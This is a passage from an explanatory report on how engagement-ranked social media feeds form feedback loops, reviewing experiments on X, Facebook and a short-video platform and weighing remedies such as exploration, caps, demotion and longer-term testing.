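People wanted the political tweets in the engagement feed less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

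Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between these feeds. Engagement ranking had supplied about half of the tweets people could choose from, so selecting from the whole platform might have turned up more civil posts from the other side.

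Ranking doesn't amplify the same things on every platform. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month experiment conducted with Meta on its platforms Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part, and a random group got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one.

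The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, so the usual ranking had been promoting them. But it increased political posts by 15.2% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, which means the usual ranking had been reducing both. A ranking can combine predicted engagement with penalties for sources the company distrusts, and an experiment that removes the whole ranking can't separate their effects.

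X's ranking promoted political posts. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Several hundred of the 4,965 people who finished also ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds.

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but the algorithm increased their share only from 32% to 33%. It also promoted political activists and entertainment. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

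### Why a chronological feed isn't neutral

All of these comparisons use a chronological feed as the baseline, which favours accounts that post often. A newspaper that posts 40 times a day gets 40 times as many slots as a friend who posts once. News outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in X's chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. X could be demoting news, correcting for how often news outlets post, or both.

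A chronological feed also reflects earlier ranking, because people follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect among people who used the chronological feed before the experiment. They compared the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm with the feeds of people who never switched. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group's chronological feeds, an increase of 60%.

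Someone who compared only one person's two feeds would count those extra posts as part of the baseline and underestimate the algorithm's effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their comparison, which captured feeds at a single moment, after Twitter's ranking had already influenced them.

Researchers can also use people's values as the standard. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values those users said they held, and traced the mismatch to what people engage with. This standard doesn't depend on how often accounts post, but it does depend on how accurately people describe their own values.

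### Whether exposure changes opinions

In the 2020 experiment, the large changes in what people saw had no significant effect on their political knowledge or attitudes, including affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party. People on the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed reduced use by about a fifth.

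Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people on the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also use recommenders. The experiment therefore didn't take people away from algorithmic feeds altogether, which may have reduced any effect on their opinions.

Companion experiments that changed the feed in other ways also had no measurable effect on political attitudes. One removed reshared posts from Facebook, which cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news. Another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. An experiment published in *Science Advances* in July 2026 cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. But the average user had seen little of that content to begin with, as *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) points out,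 so most people's feeds can't have changed much.

Meta helped choose the research questions but could not block the findings. Iyer reports that the project's independent rapporteur called the work rigorous but thought Meta's role had limited the researchers' independence.

Changing people's exposure to only the most hostile political posts did affect their feelings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, a browser extension began to rearrange some participants' feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension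 moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had a separate control group with an unchanged feed.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The team equates each shift with three or more years of change in Americans' feelings about the other party. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be very small. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

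The two treatments had effects of similar size, even though one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. If only the number of posts mattered, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase. The added posts all favored the participant's own side, which may have made them more persuasive. The intervals are wide enough that chance could also explain the similarity.

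Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. This could still be consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that engagement ranking favours hostility, because the participants' feeds contained only posts that X had already selected. If X shows mild political posts only when it predicts high engagement, the mild and hostile posts in a feed will get similar engagement, even if hostile posts get more across the whole site.

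This experiment may have found an effect when the Meta ones didn't partly because it changed only one aspect of the feed. A chronological feed on Facebook showed people less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content, and these changes could have moved attitudes in different directions. Participants on X also saw more politics, which made up 32% of the posts they viewed before the feeds changed, compared with 13.5% on Facebook in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people only during the experiment and the day after it ended, so they can't tell how long the effect lasted.

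### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

Liu and colleagues built a site resembling YouTube and tested what happens when people choose from slanted recommendations. Across four experiments with 8,883 participants, they looked for effects of filter bubbles and of "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become more extreme over time.

In the three filter-bubble experiments, participants started with one video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. A slanted recommender offered three videos that agreed with the last one watched and one that disagreed, while a balanced one offered two of each. In the rabbit-hole experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence that either became more extreme or didn't.

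The slanted recommendations changed what people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect. Sessions were short, averaging 23 minutes of viewing, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

The difference between the two filter-bubble conditions was also smaller than it sounds. If someone clicks at random, the slanted recommender gives a 75% chance that the next video takes the same side as the opening one. The chance falls to 62.5% for the video after that, then to about 56% and 53%. With the balanced recommender, it is always 50%. Over four choices, the slanted recommender adds only about half a video on the opening side. Someone who always picked their own side would watch only that side with either recommender, because both always offered at least one such video.

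The results therefore count against the idea that a short session with a slanted recommender radicalises most viewers, but they reveal little about the effects of years of watching. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects. The researchers also can't rule out a stronger effect on a small group of susceptible people.

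### Switching the algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took a ranked feed away from people who had used one for years. On X, Gauthier and colleagues could also test the opposite change, because 24% of their participants already used the chronological feed.

Among those 1,206 people, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The effects seem to have been mainly among Republicans and independents. Neither party identification nor affective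 polarization changed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the 3,759 people who had been using it. The estimated effect was a 0.017 increase in the index, whereas a reversal of the effect of switching it on would have been a decrease of about 0.12. The estimate for this larger group was also more precise.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. People follow conservative activists the algorithm shows them, then keep seeing those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who didn't. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

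The bedtime campaign's effects also outlasted the boost, but in that case it was because the recommender had stored what it learned. On X, the algorithm's influence persisted through the accounts users followed.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated than the other group, and used X more often for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast in results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. For example, someone who actively avoids an algorithm might react more strongly to getting one.

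If the explanation is right, the 2020 results can't show that Facebook's ranking had no political effect. Participants had already chosen friends, groups and pages while using it, and they kept them throughout the experiment. Deactivating an account removes those sources, and deactivation did reduce polarization in a 2018 experiment. But it also removes everything else on the platform, so it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. X in 2023 also had a different owner and promoted different content, so its effects may not apply to Facebook in 2020.

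### The parts of the loop that one person's feed can't test

The table lists which links in the loop each design covers.

| Study | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, Pecher and colleagues | How a feed responds to behaviour | How people and creators respond to the feed |
| Milli and colleagues | What ranking selects and how readers react at once | Lasting changes in attitudes and later behaviour |
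| Piccardi and colleagues | How hostile posts affect feelings within days | Whether changed feelings lead the ranking to show more hostility |
| Liu and colleagues | How recommendations affect choices and opinions in one session | Repeated sessions and learning from each viewer's history |
| Guess and colleagues | What three months without ranking change | What earlier ranking had already changed |
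| Gauthier and colleagues | How ranking affects posts seen, accounts followed and opinions over seven weeks | Effects that take years to build |

None of these studies changed the whole platform. In the Meta experiments, most of the participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, which still influenced what those friends saw and shared. A person with a chronological feed therefore still saw posts that an algorithm had helped to spread. Creators also had no reason to change what they made, because only a tiny part of their audience had switched.

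An experiment on one person's feed can make a loop look weaker than it is. Suppose that person's own learning loop has a gain of 0.5 and the social loop has a gain of 0.3. The experiment would show the loop doubling an initial push, since 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2. If the company changed everyone's feed, both loops would operate and the push would grow to five times its size, since 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5. Real gains could be much smaller, but the experiment would still miss the social loop.

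Milli and colleagues raise the possibility that people learn to post more of what the algorithm rewards, as the research on outrage suggests. If so, the algorithm's long-run effect on content could be larger than a comparison of two feeds at one moment can show. Such a comparison could also overstate the effect, because creators' competition for attention can weaken the effect of a change that everyone gets.

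A platform could test the social loop by changing the ranking for randomly chosen communities with few links between them, such as speakers of different languages. Everyone in a chosen community would get the new feed, including its creators, who would need months to notice which posts now did well and adapt. But the experiment would compare a few dozen communities instead of thousands of individuals, so it could easily miss shifts in opinion as small as those on X.

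## Ways to slow a loop and how they can fail

A company can slow a loop without knowing exactly how strong it is. The gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its links, so halving the gain of any one link halves the gain of the loop. If the loop's gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, it multiplies an initial push by about 1.7 instead of 5. The table lists seven ways to slow a loop and the part of the loop each one acts on.

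| Brake | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Shows posts the ranking would have left out, which also adds them to the log |
| Caps on topics or authors | Limit how much exposure high scores can bring |
| A growing pool of items | Gives the ranking more candidates to spread exposure over |
| Slower learning rates | Reduce how much each click changes the model |
| Calibration | Ties the mix of topics in the feed to the person's earlier choices |
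| Demotion | Lowers the scores of chosen content after the model has made its predictions |
| Breaks | Interrupt the user, who then produces fewer new clicks |

Researchers have studied most of these only in simulations. Demotion and breaks have better evidence, because companies have tried them on live feeds.

### Exploration can slow a loop or speed it up

Exploration weakens the learning loop because some of the feed no longer depends on earlier clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with a user whose agreement with a topic is a number x between 0 and 1. Each recommendation r moves it a little:

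new x = (1 − α)x + αr

Here α is the user's sensitivity. The recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, so people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 end up at opposite extremes. When the recommender picked r at random a fifth of the time, the simulated users did not reach the extremes.

If a fifth of recommendations are random, the average recommendation for someone above 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so their opinion hovers around 0.9 instead of reaching 1. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the recommendation (x × r), which falls from 1 to about 0.81 for this person. The platform therefore gives up almost a fifth of their engagement to moderate their opinion by a tenth. De Pasquale and colleagues call random selection crude and would rather look for items that offer a new viewpoint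 but suit the user in other ways.

Exploration can also speed up degeneracy. Jiang and colleagues found that a little random noise in the rankings of the Oracle, their perfectly accurate recommender, had this effect because it uncovered the items whose appeal to the user grew fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneracy again, because they often replaced those items with others.

This is awkward for companies because most of them will accept only a little exploration. They also explore mainly to find out what people respond to, and that is how they discover the fastest-growing interests.

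Random recommendations may also lead people to look outside the feed, where the users in Chee and colleagues' simulation find harmful items. When the simulation used data on action films, users had a 16.2% chance of choosing a harmful film if recommendations were random, and a 7.1% chance if an ordinary ranking picked the films each user initially liked most.

### Caps, floors and new items

A cap limits how much exposure a high score can bring. In the earlier example of a feed with fixed tastes, cooking's share of the slots reached 97.5% after 20 updates. With a cap of 60%, the share would reach the cap at the third update and stay there. The feed would then get 112 clicks per 1,000 slots instead of 119, a loss of about 6% that would count against the cap in an A/B test.

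A cap can also fail by limiting the wrong thing. A limit on authors, like X's, doesn't limit topics. If watching cookery videos makes someone like cookery more, 600 of them per round may still be enough to keep strengthening that taste. Under the conditions of Jiang and colleagues' theorem on strong degeneracy, a cap on an item's share of the feed can only slow the drift.

Limiting how many times a user ever sees an item would prevent this, but it requires a constant supply of new items. A feed that has 50 slots a day and shows each item at most three times needs at least 17 new items every day. The pool has to grow at least in proportion to time.

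Jiang and colleagues tested this with a pool of 100 items, five slots per step and 10,000 steps. The pool grew slowly to 600 items in one version and quickly to 50,100 in another. Slow growth stopped degeneracy when the recommender chose at random, and nearly stopped it for UCB, which always tries new items first. Thompson sampling, which explores new items less, needed the fast growth. The two recommenders with perfect information drove interests to extremes at either rate because they kept choosing whatever the user liked most or whatever grew fastest, and new items help only if the recommender shows them.

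The theory applies to categories as well as single items. Platforms get new videos every second, and X already avoids repeating posts, but a thousand new cookery videos don't limit someone's exposure to cookery.

Platforms can also set a floor, a minimum share of exposure for creators whom the popularity loop would otherwise drive away. De Pasquale and colleagues describe an example with 210 users and three creators. One creator appeals to 200 of the users. The second appeals to the other ten, who value this creator's work at 0.9 and the popular creator's at 0.2. Hardly anyone likes the third. Creators tend to quit if they get less than 10% of all exposure.

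An ordinary ranking gives the niche creator 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8%. The creator probably leaves, and the ten fans are left with content they value at 0.2. Guaranteeing every creator slightly more than 10% of recommendations keeps the niche creator but also forces the unpopular creator's work on people. A guaranteed minimum that rises with how much users value a creator's work keeps the niche creator and avoids this problem. However, the equal minimum could be better if the unpopular creator were the only source of some political viewpoint.

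### Slower learning and calibration

A recommender can also respond less to each click. Kalimeris and colleagues simulated this by shrinking the learning rate, which sets how far one round of feedback moves the system's estimate of the user. In one version, the rate fell to half its starting value after 20 rounds, a third after 40, and so on, so the steps over 200 rounds add up to about 59 full-sized ones. The feed stayed more varied. But the proof that the user vector always grows holds for any learning rate, so in this model slower learning only delays the drift.

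Kalimeris and colleagues thought it infeasible to change these parameters in a production system, so they didn't test the idea on real users. Slower learning would also make a feed slower to adapt to real changes in a user's interests. Someone who had just given up alcohol would keep getting cocktail videos for longer.

Calibration keeps each topic's share of the feed close to its share of the person's past choices. De Pasquale and colleagues mention it as one way to stop disparities from growing, but they don't test it. Its effect depends heavily on which past choices the company uses. The feed with fixed tastes divided each round's slots in proportion to the clicks in the round before, so it was in effect calibrated to the latest clicks, and that rule produced a runaway loop.

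If the company instead kept using the first round's 60 clicks on cooking and 50 on news, cooking would stay at 54.5% of the feed. But the feed would ignore any later interest in news. Using click rates rather than click counts would solve both problems, as long as the feed kept showing enough of each topic to measure its rate. The rates of 12% for cooking and 10% for news give the same 54.5%, and they would change if the person's tastes did. But they would also reflect any change in taste that the feed itself had caused.

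### A penalty that has no effect

A company might try to reduce harm by subtracting a penalty from the quantity its recommender maximises. Chee and colleagues proved that this can have no effect at all. Let c be the chance that the user accepts a recommendation, and h the chance that whatever they choose on their own is harmful. The total chance of harm is then (1 − c)h. With a penalty of strength λ, the recommender maximises

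c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

If the recommender treats the user's tastes as fixed, h is a constant, and the expression is largest when c is largest. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger would not change the feed. The penalty matters only if the recommender accounts for how its choices will change h.

One repair is to find the best feed for the user's current tastes, predict how that feed will change those tastes, and repeat. This also fails, because the recommender still picks the most clickable feed at each step. Chee and colleagues proved that the result can fall short of the best feed by any amount.

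Their own method optimises the feed and the resulting tastes together. They tested it with profiles of 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, counting a film as harmful if it had the worst rating in any category of IMDb's parental guide. For action films, simulated users accepted 81.0% of recommendations and chose harmful films 5.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% and 7.1% for a system that ignored changes in taste. For fantasy films, the method barely beat the repeated procedure. The simulated users followed the same equations that the method used for planning, so the tests can't show how well it would work if real tastes changed differently.

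### Facebook's demotion trial

Demotion is simpler because it lowers a score without modeling how tastes change. Kalimeris and colleagues tested it on Facebook's video recommender. A classifier estimated how likely each video was to contain borderline nudity, meaning nudity mild enough to comply with the site's rules. The trial covered people who had seen a lot of these videos, averaging more than 25% of what they saw over a week. Facebook multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people, while a control group of the same size got the usual ranking.

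The trial lasted three weeks. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first, but the treated group saw less and less. The treated group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that too much of this content was giving people a bad experience. That is plausible, but they report neither a margin of error nor a significance test for the 2%, and "up to" suggests it was the largest of several figures. They also don't report what happened after the demotion ended, so the trial can't show whether the treated group had lost interest in the videos or merely saw fewer of them. Demotion doesn't always raise engagement, either. When Facebook demoted posts that users had judged "bad for the world", people opened the app less often.

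The same demotion can be far too weak or far too strong, depending on where it enters the loop. Suppose a company wants to reduce cooking in the feed with fixed tastes, where cooking has reached 86% of slots. Dividing cooking's odds by ten once would lower its share to 38%, but the odds would still grow by a factor of 1.2 per round and recover within 13 rounds. If the company applied the cut every round and based each round's slots on the previous round's, the odds would shrink to 12% of their previous value each time. Cooking's share would fall to 43%, then 8%, then 1%.

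### A brake that adjusts itself

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fixed remedies can fail because the loop keeps running and can undo them. Control engineers would instead measure the result and adjust the brake, as a thermostat does. This adds a balancing loop to the reinforcing one. The simplest version, a proportional controller, ranks items by

adjusted score = predicted relevance + γ × shortfall

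The shortfall is how far a kind of content has fallen behind a target, and it is zero if the content is on schedule or ahead. The setting γ determines how strongly the ranking responds to the shortfall.

Suppose the target is 70 news posts a week. After three days, the user should have seen 30. If they have seen only 22, the shortfall is 8, and with γ = 0.01 every news post gets an extra 0.08. If an election makes news so relevant that they have already seen 40, the controller adds nothing. The feed only has to reach its target by the end of the week, so it can show most of the news when people want it, which loses less engagement than a daily quota would.

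If γ is too small, the feed misses its target, and if it is too large, one missing post can push news above everything else. The rule began as a heuristic, but De Pasquale and colleagues explain that it also follows from a standard method for maximising relevance under such a constraint.

The controller works because the company can count the news posts it has shown, but it can't count changes in taste. Showing a user all 70 posts meets the target even if the user scrolls past every one. Someone must also choose the target, which requires knowing how months of exposure affect users and creators. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that few validated models of this exist, and they kept their own simulations deliberately simple.

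### The bedtime campaign in full

Breaks act on the user instead of the ranking. In the experiments described earlier, people watched less Netflix with autoplay off and used their phones less when they could set time limits. The bedtime campaign was different because its reminder was a video in the feed, so the recommender could learn from how people responded to it.

Luo and colleagues ran the experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The platform asked 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, to record friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the messages lasted less than thirty seconds.

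The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, and the researchers analysed 100,000 people from each. The late-night boost added a small constant to the reminders' scores until one had appeared in a person's feed, so nobody got more than one boosted showing.

Only 18.5% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across one without the boost. During the campaign week, late-night use rose 14.75% and total use rose 2.18%, averaged across the whole treatment group, including those who got no reminder. For a typical user, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day.

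The researchers also estimated the effect on people who got a reminder only because of the boost. Their late-night use rose by 93% and their total use by 13.5%. The 93% is probably too high as a measure of how much their habits changed, because it compares the increase with average late-night use among all users, including the third or so of the sample who never opened the app at night during the campaign.

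The next table shows how long the effects lasted. It uses weekly totals, which give slightly different figures for the campaign week.

| Weeks after the campaign | Increase in late-night use | Increase in total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign week) | 13.82% | 2.07% |
| 1 | 6.93% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 4.95% | 0.94% |
| 6 | 4.80% | 0.85% |
| 7 | 4.15% | No clear effect |
| 8 | 3.60% | No clear effect |

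Because the platform chose the groups at random, these differences are good evidence that the boost increased use, even after it ended. The evidence is much stronger for late-night use than for total use. The increases in total use after the campaign were only about twice their standard errors, and some were less than that. As a check, the researchers compared people in each group who never used the app at night during the campaign and found no difference.

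The message may have worked on a few people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this could easily be chance.

### Why the reminders backfired

Randomisation can't show why use rose. Luo and colleagues assume that the platform changes a feed only when new evidence moves its estimate of a person's taste far enough, which could explain how the recommender kept missing some people's taste for celebrity content. Suppose a person's true interest is 0.5, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. Ordinary use might close a fifth of the gap, which moves the estimate by 0.06 and leaves the feed as it was. If the campaign's evidence closes half the gap, the estimate moves by 0.15, and the feed changes and stays changed.

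In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime, sports and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of books, cars and news. Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most.

But these shifts were small. Celebrity entertainment made up about 2% of the feed, and after the campaign that share rose by only 0.58% in relative terms. Even if the whole increase went to the people who saw a reminder because of the boost, each would have received only about two more celebrity videos a week out of roughly 2,800. This seems too little to explain the extra use alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each topic, since people became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost every category.

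Cause and effect could also partly run the other way. The researchers compared whole days of recommendations, so if late-night feeds normally contain more games and anime, people who stayed up later would see more of both even if the recommender had learned nothing. Comparing only daytime feeds would help test this.

The researchers also considered whether the reminders had acted as advertisements. A friendly message from a famous singer could make viewers want more celebrity videos, regardless of what the recommender learned. If so, viewers should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the feed offered them. Instead, watching increased across topics, with no clear link to how closely a topic was related to celebrities. This suggests that the reminders did not act as advertisements for celebrity content in particular.

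The videos might also have made people like the platform more in general. Luo and colleagues doubt this because time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't rise. They also argue that one video in 400 is very little advertising. But one video in 400 is also very little training data, so this argument is about as strong against their own explanation. They acknowledge they can't fully rule out an advertising effect.

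The evidence on who responded is weak too. If the recommender had been correcting its mistakes, the campaign should have had the largest effect on feeds with a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had some evidence of those users' interest, but not conclusive evidence. The estimates fit this pattern. Celebrity content's share rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups just below the top fifth and did not rise in the top fifth. But the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Forced exploration is still a good explanation for the changes in the feeds, but it is uncertain how much of the extra viewing it caused.

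### How to test a brake

A company that tests a brake should keep comparing the groups after it removes the brake. In the bedtime experiment, the effect on late-night use halved in the first week after the campaign, then faded slowly but had not disappeared when measurement stopped. Facebook could have learned more from its demotion trial by restoring the usual scores and tracking how quickly the borderline videos came back. An immediate return would suggest that the demotion had hidden the videos without changing what the system had learned.

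The company should record what the recommender offers as well as what people watch. Someone might watch more cookery because the feed offers more of it or because they accept more of what it offers, and viewing time alone can't separate the two. Luo and colleagues could examine both because they had logs of every recommendation. Briefly giving both groups the same random mix of videos, as in the test for preference drift proposed earlier, would give stronger evidence.

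If the treatment and control groups share a model, what it learns from treated users can also change the control group's feeds, which makes the treatment's effect look smaller. Luo and colleagues think this spillover was limited because only 10% of users were in the treatment group. A company could avoid the problem by training a separate copy of the model on each group's data.

Tests like these can also help a company increase use. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run similar campaigns to discover tastes their recommenders have missed, and they recognise that this conflicts with the goal of getting people to bed.

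## How the benefits and costs are weighed

Companies usually decide whether to slow a feedback loop based on an A/B test lasting a few weeks. These tests measure increases in use well, but measure most kinds of harm badly or not at all.

### What a short test leaves out

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a policy report by 16 experts on recommender systems, says that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. An engineer can point to this quarter's extra viewing time in a performance review. If the same change makes people tire of the app next year, another team will probably have to explain the loss.

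A longer trial can reveal effects that a short one would miss. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Facebook's analytics staff, describes a test in which one group got only the few notifications that Facebook expected them to value most. They used the app less at first, but the drop shrank over the following months, and they eventually used it more than the control group.

Suppose the effect of such a change on use after t weeks is 1 − 4 × 0.9ᵗ per cent. Use falls by 3% at the start and is still down 2.2% after two weeks, so an ordinary test would reject the change. Use takes about 13 weeks to return to its old level, and the company needs about 40 weeks to make up the lost use. A team with quarterly targets would see only losses in the first quarter, even though the change eventually raises use by 1%.

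Harm to a small group can look like success when results are averaged. If a change makes 99% of users watch 1% more and the other 1% watch twice as much, mostly late at night, average viewing rises by 1.99%, and about half of that gain comes from the people who are losing sleep.

The test's results don't show how much users sleep. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which heavy social media use cut into teenagers' sleep, which can lead to depression and trouble with learning. They say researchers still need to find out how much engagement-based feeds contribute to this.

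### When more use means less value

A company that treats engagement as a measure of value assumes that people watch what they want to watch. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) instead model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking. They compare the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest wants more and refills the bowl, but the guest had hoped to eat less.

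The platform in their model aims only to make its users better off, but it can observe only their engagement. It can still make them worse off.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose someone opens an app to read a friend's message, which is worth 5 points to the forward-looking self. After each item, the impulsive self continues to another with probability p. The forward-looking self loses 1 point for each extra item, because the time could have been better spent. The average visit lasts 1/(1 − p) items, the same formula as for loop gain, and is worth 5 − p/(1 − p) points.

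| Chance of carrying on | Average items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

Making the feed harder to leave raises use fivefold but makes each visit less valuable to the user. Once the chance of continuing exceeds five in six, a visit has negative value, and someone who could plan ahead would stop opening the app. Use in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can follow the same pattern, rising steadily until people suddenly quit "cold turkey".

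If each extra item added 1 point instead of subtracting 1, the same rise in use would increase the value of a visit from 6 points to 14, but the engagement data would be the same in both cases.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the site's rules, even when people later say they dislike them. He called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues disagree, arguing that the ranking itself gives creators a reason to make such posts.

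People who regret their visits to a platform may keep returning out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention doesn't reliably show that users benefit. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 if other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have the other students give it up along with them. A student who keeps using TikTok but would prefer that everyone quit still counts as a retained user.

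People don't always judge better when they plan ahead, though. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009) that customers of an online DVD rental service kept serious films longer than light ones before returning them. Perhaps they lacked the willpower to watch the serious films, or had ordered films they thought they ought to like. A feed based only on what people aspire to watch could fill up with documentaries they don't watch.

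### What else a company could measure

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) summarises a day-long workshop at which 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute tried to agree on 20 propositions. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, but adding other signals can raise it further. One reason companies don't use these signals more is that the data are scarce or poor. Another is that improving one outcome can worsen others.

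A platform can survey users about whether a post was worth their time, but it can't ask everyone about every post. It therefore trains a model on the answers to predict how other users would have answered, and adds that prediction to the ranking score. If the people who answer surveys have unusual tastes, the predictions will reflect those tastes.

Changes in wellbeing are much harder to detect in an experiment than changes in viewing time. A company needs about 157,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations. If one person in 50 responds, each group has to contain almost eight million people. Cunningham and colleagues report that the effects of ranking changes on wellbeing and polarisation are usually too small for a typical experiment to detect. A company can therefore detect a tiny gain in viewing time without knowing whether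 its users feel better or worse.

Moehring and colleagues would also give more weight to engagement that takes more effort. Writing a long comment usually takes thought, while scrolling and liking are often automatic. They admit that effort is an imperfect guide, because a long comment can be an impulsive rant.

Quality scores rate the post itself, for instance by how likely it is to be spam or contain insults. Someone has to decide what counts as quality, and people often disagree. "Bridging" avoids some of these disputes by favouring posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of one political side and 10% of the other like post A, while half of each side likes post B. The posts have the same average approval, but multiplying the two rates gives 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks higher. X's Community Notes feature, which lets users add context to posts, chooses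 notes in a similar way, but few companies have tried bridging on a whole feed.

Platforms can also let people adjust their own feeds. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use these controls, but that the choices made with them tend to agree with survey answers and quality scores.

To catch slow effects, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts continuously for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent party audit them. People in a holdout keep the old version, so comparing them with other users shows the combined effect of everything the company changed in the meantime. If a company made 20 changes that each raised use by 0.2% in a short test, use should be about 4% higher among other users than in the holdout. If it is only 1% higher, most of the gains have faded or some changes reduced the gains from others.

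A holdout that measures only how much people use a platform would still count a stronger habit as a benefit. It would also miss part of the social loop, because people in the holdout see posts from creators who have adapted to the new ranking. Moehring and colleagues therefore also want platforms to publish how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge their product teams.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

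Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" began as an attempt to value something other than time spent on the site. Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable. Weeks later, he told investors that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%.

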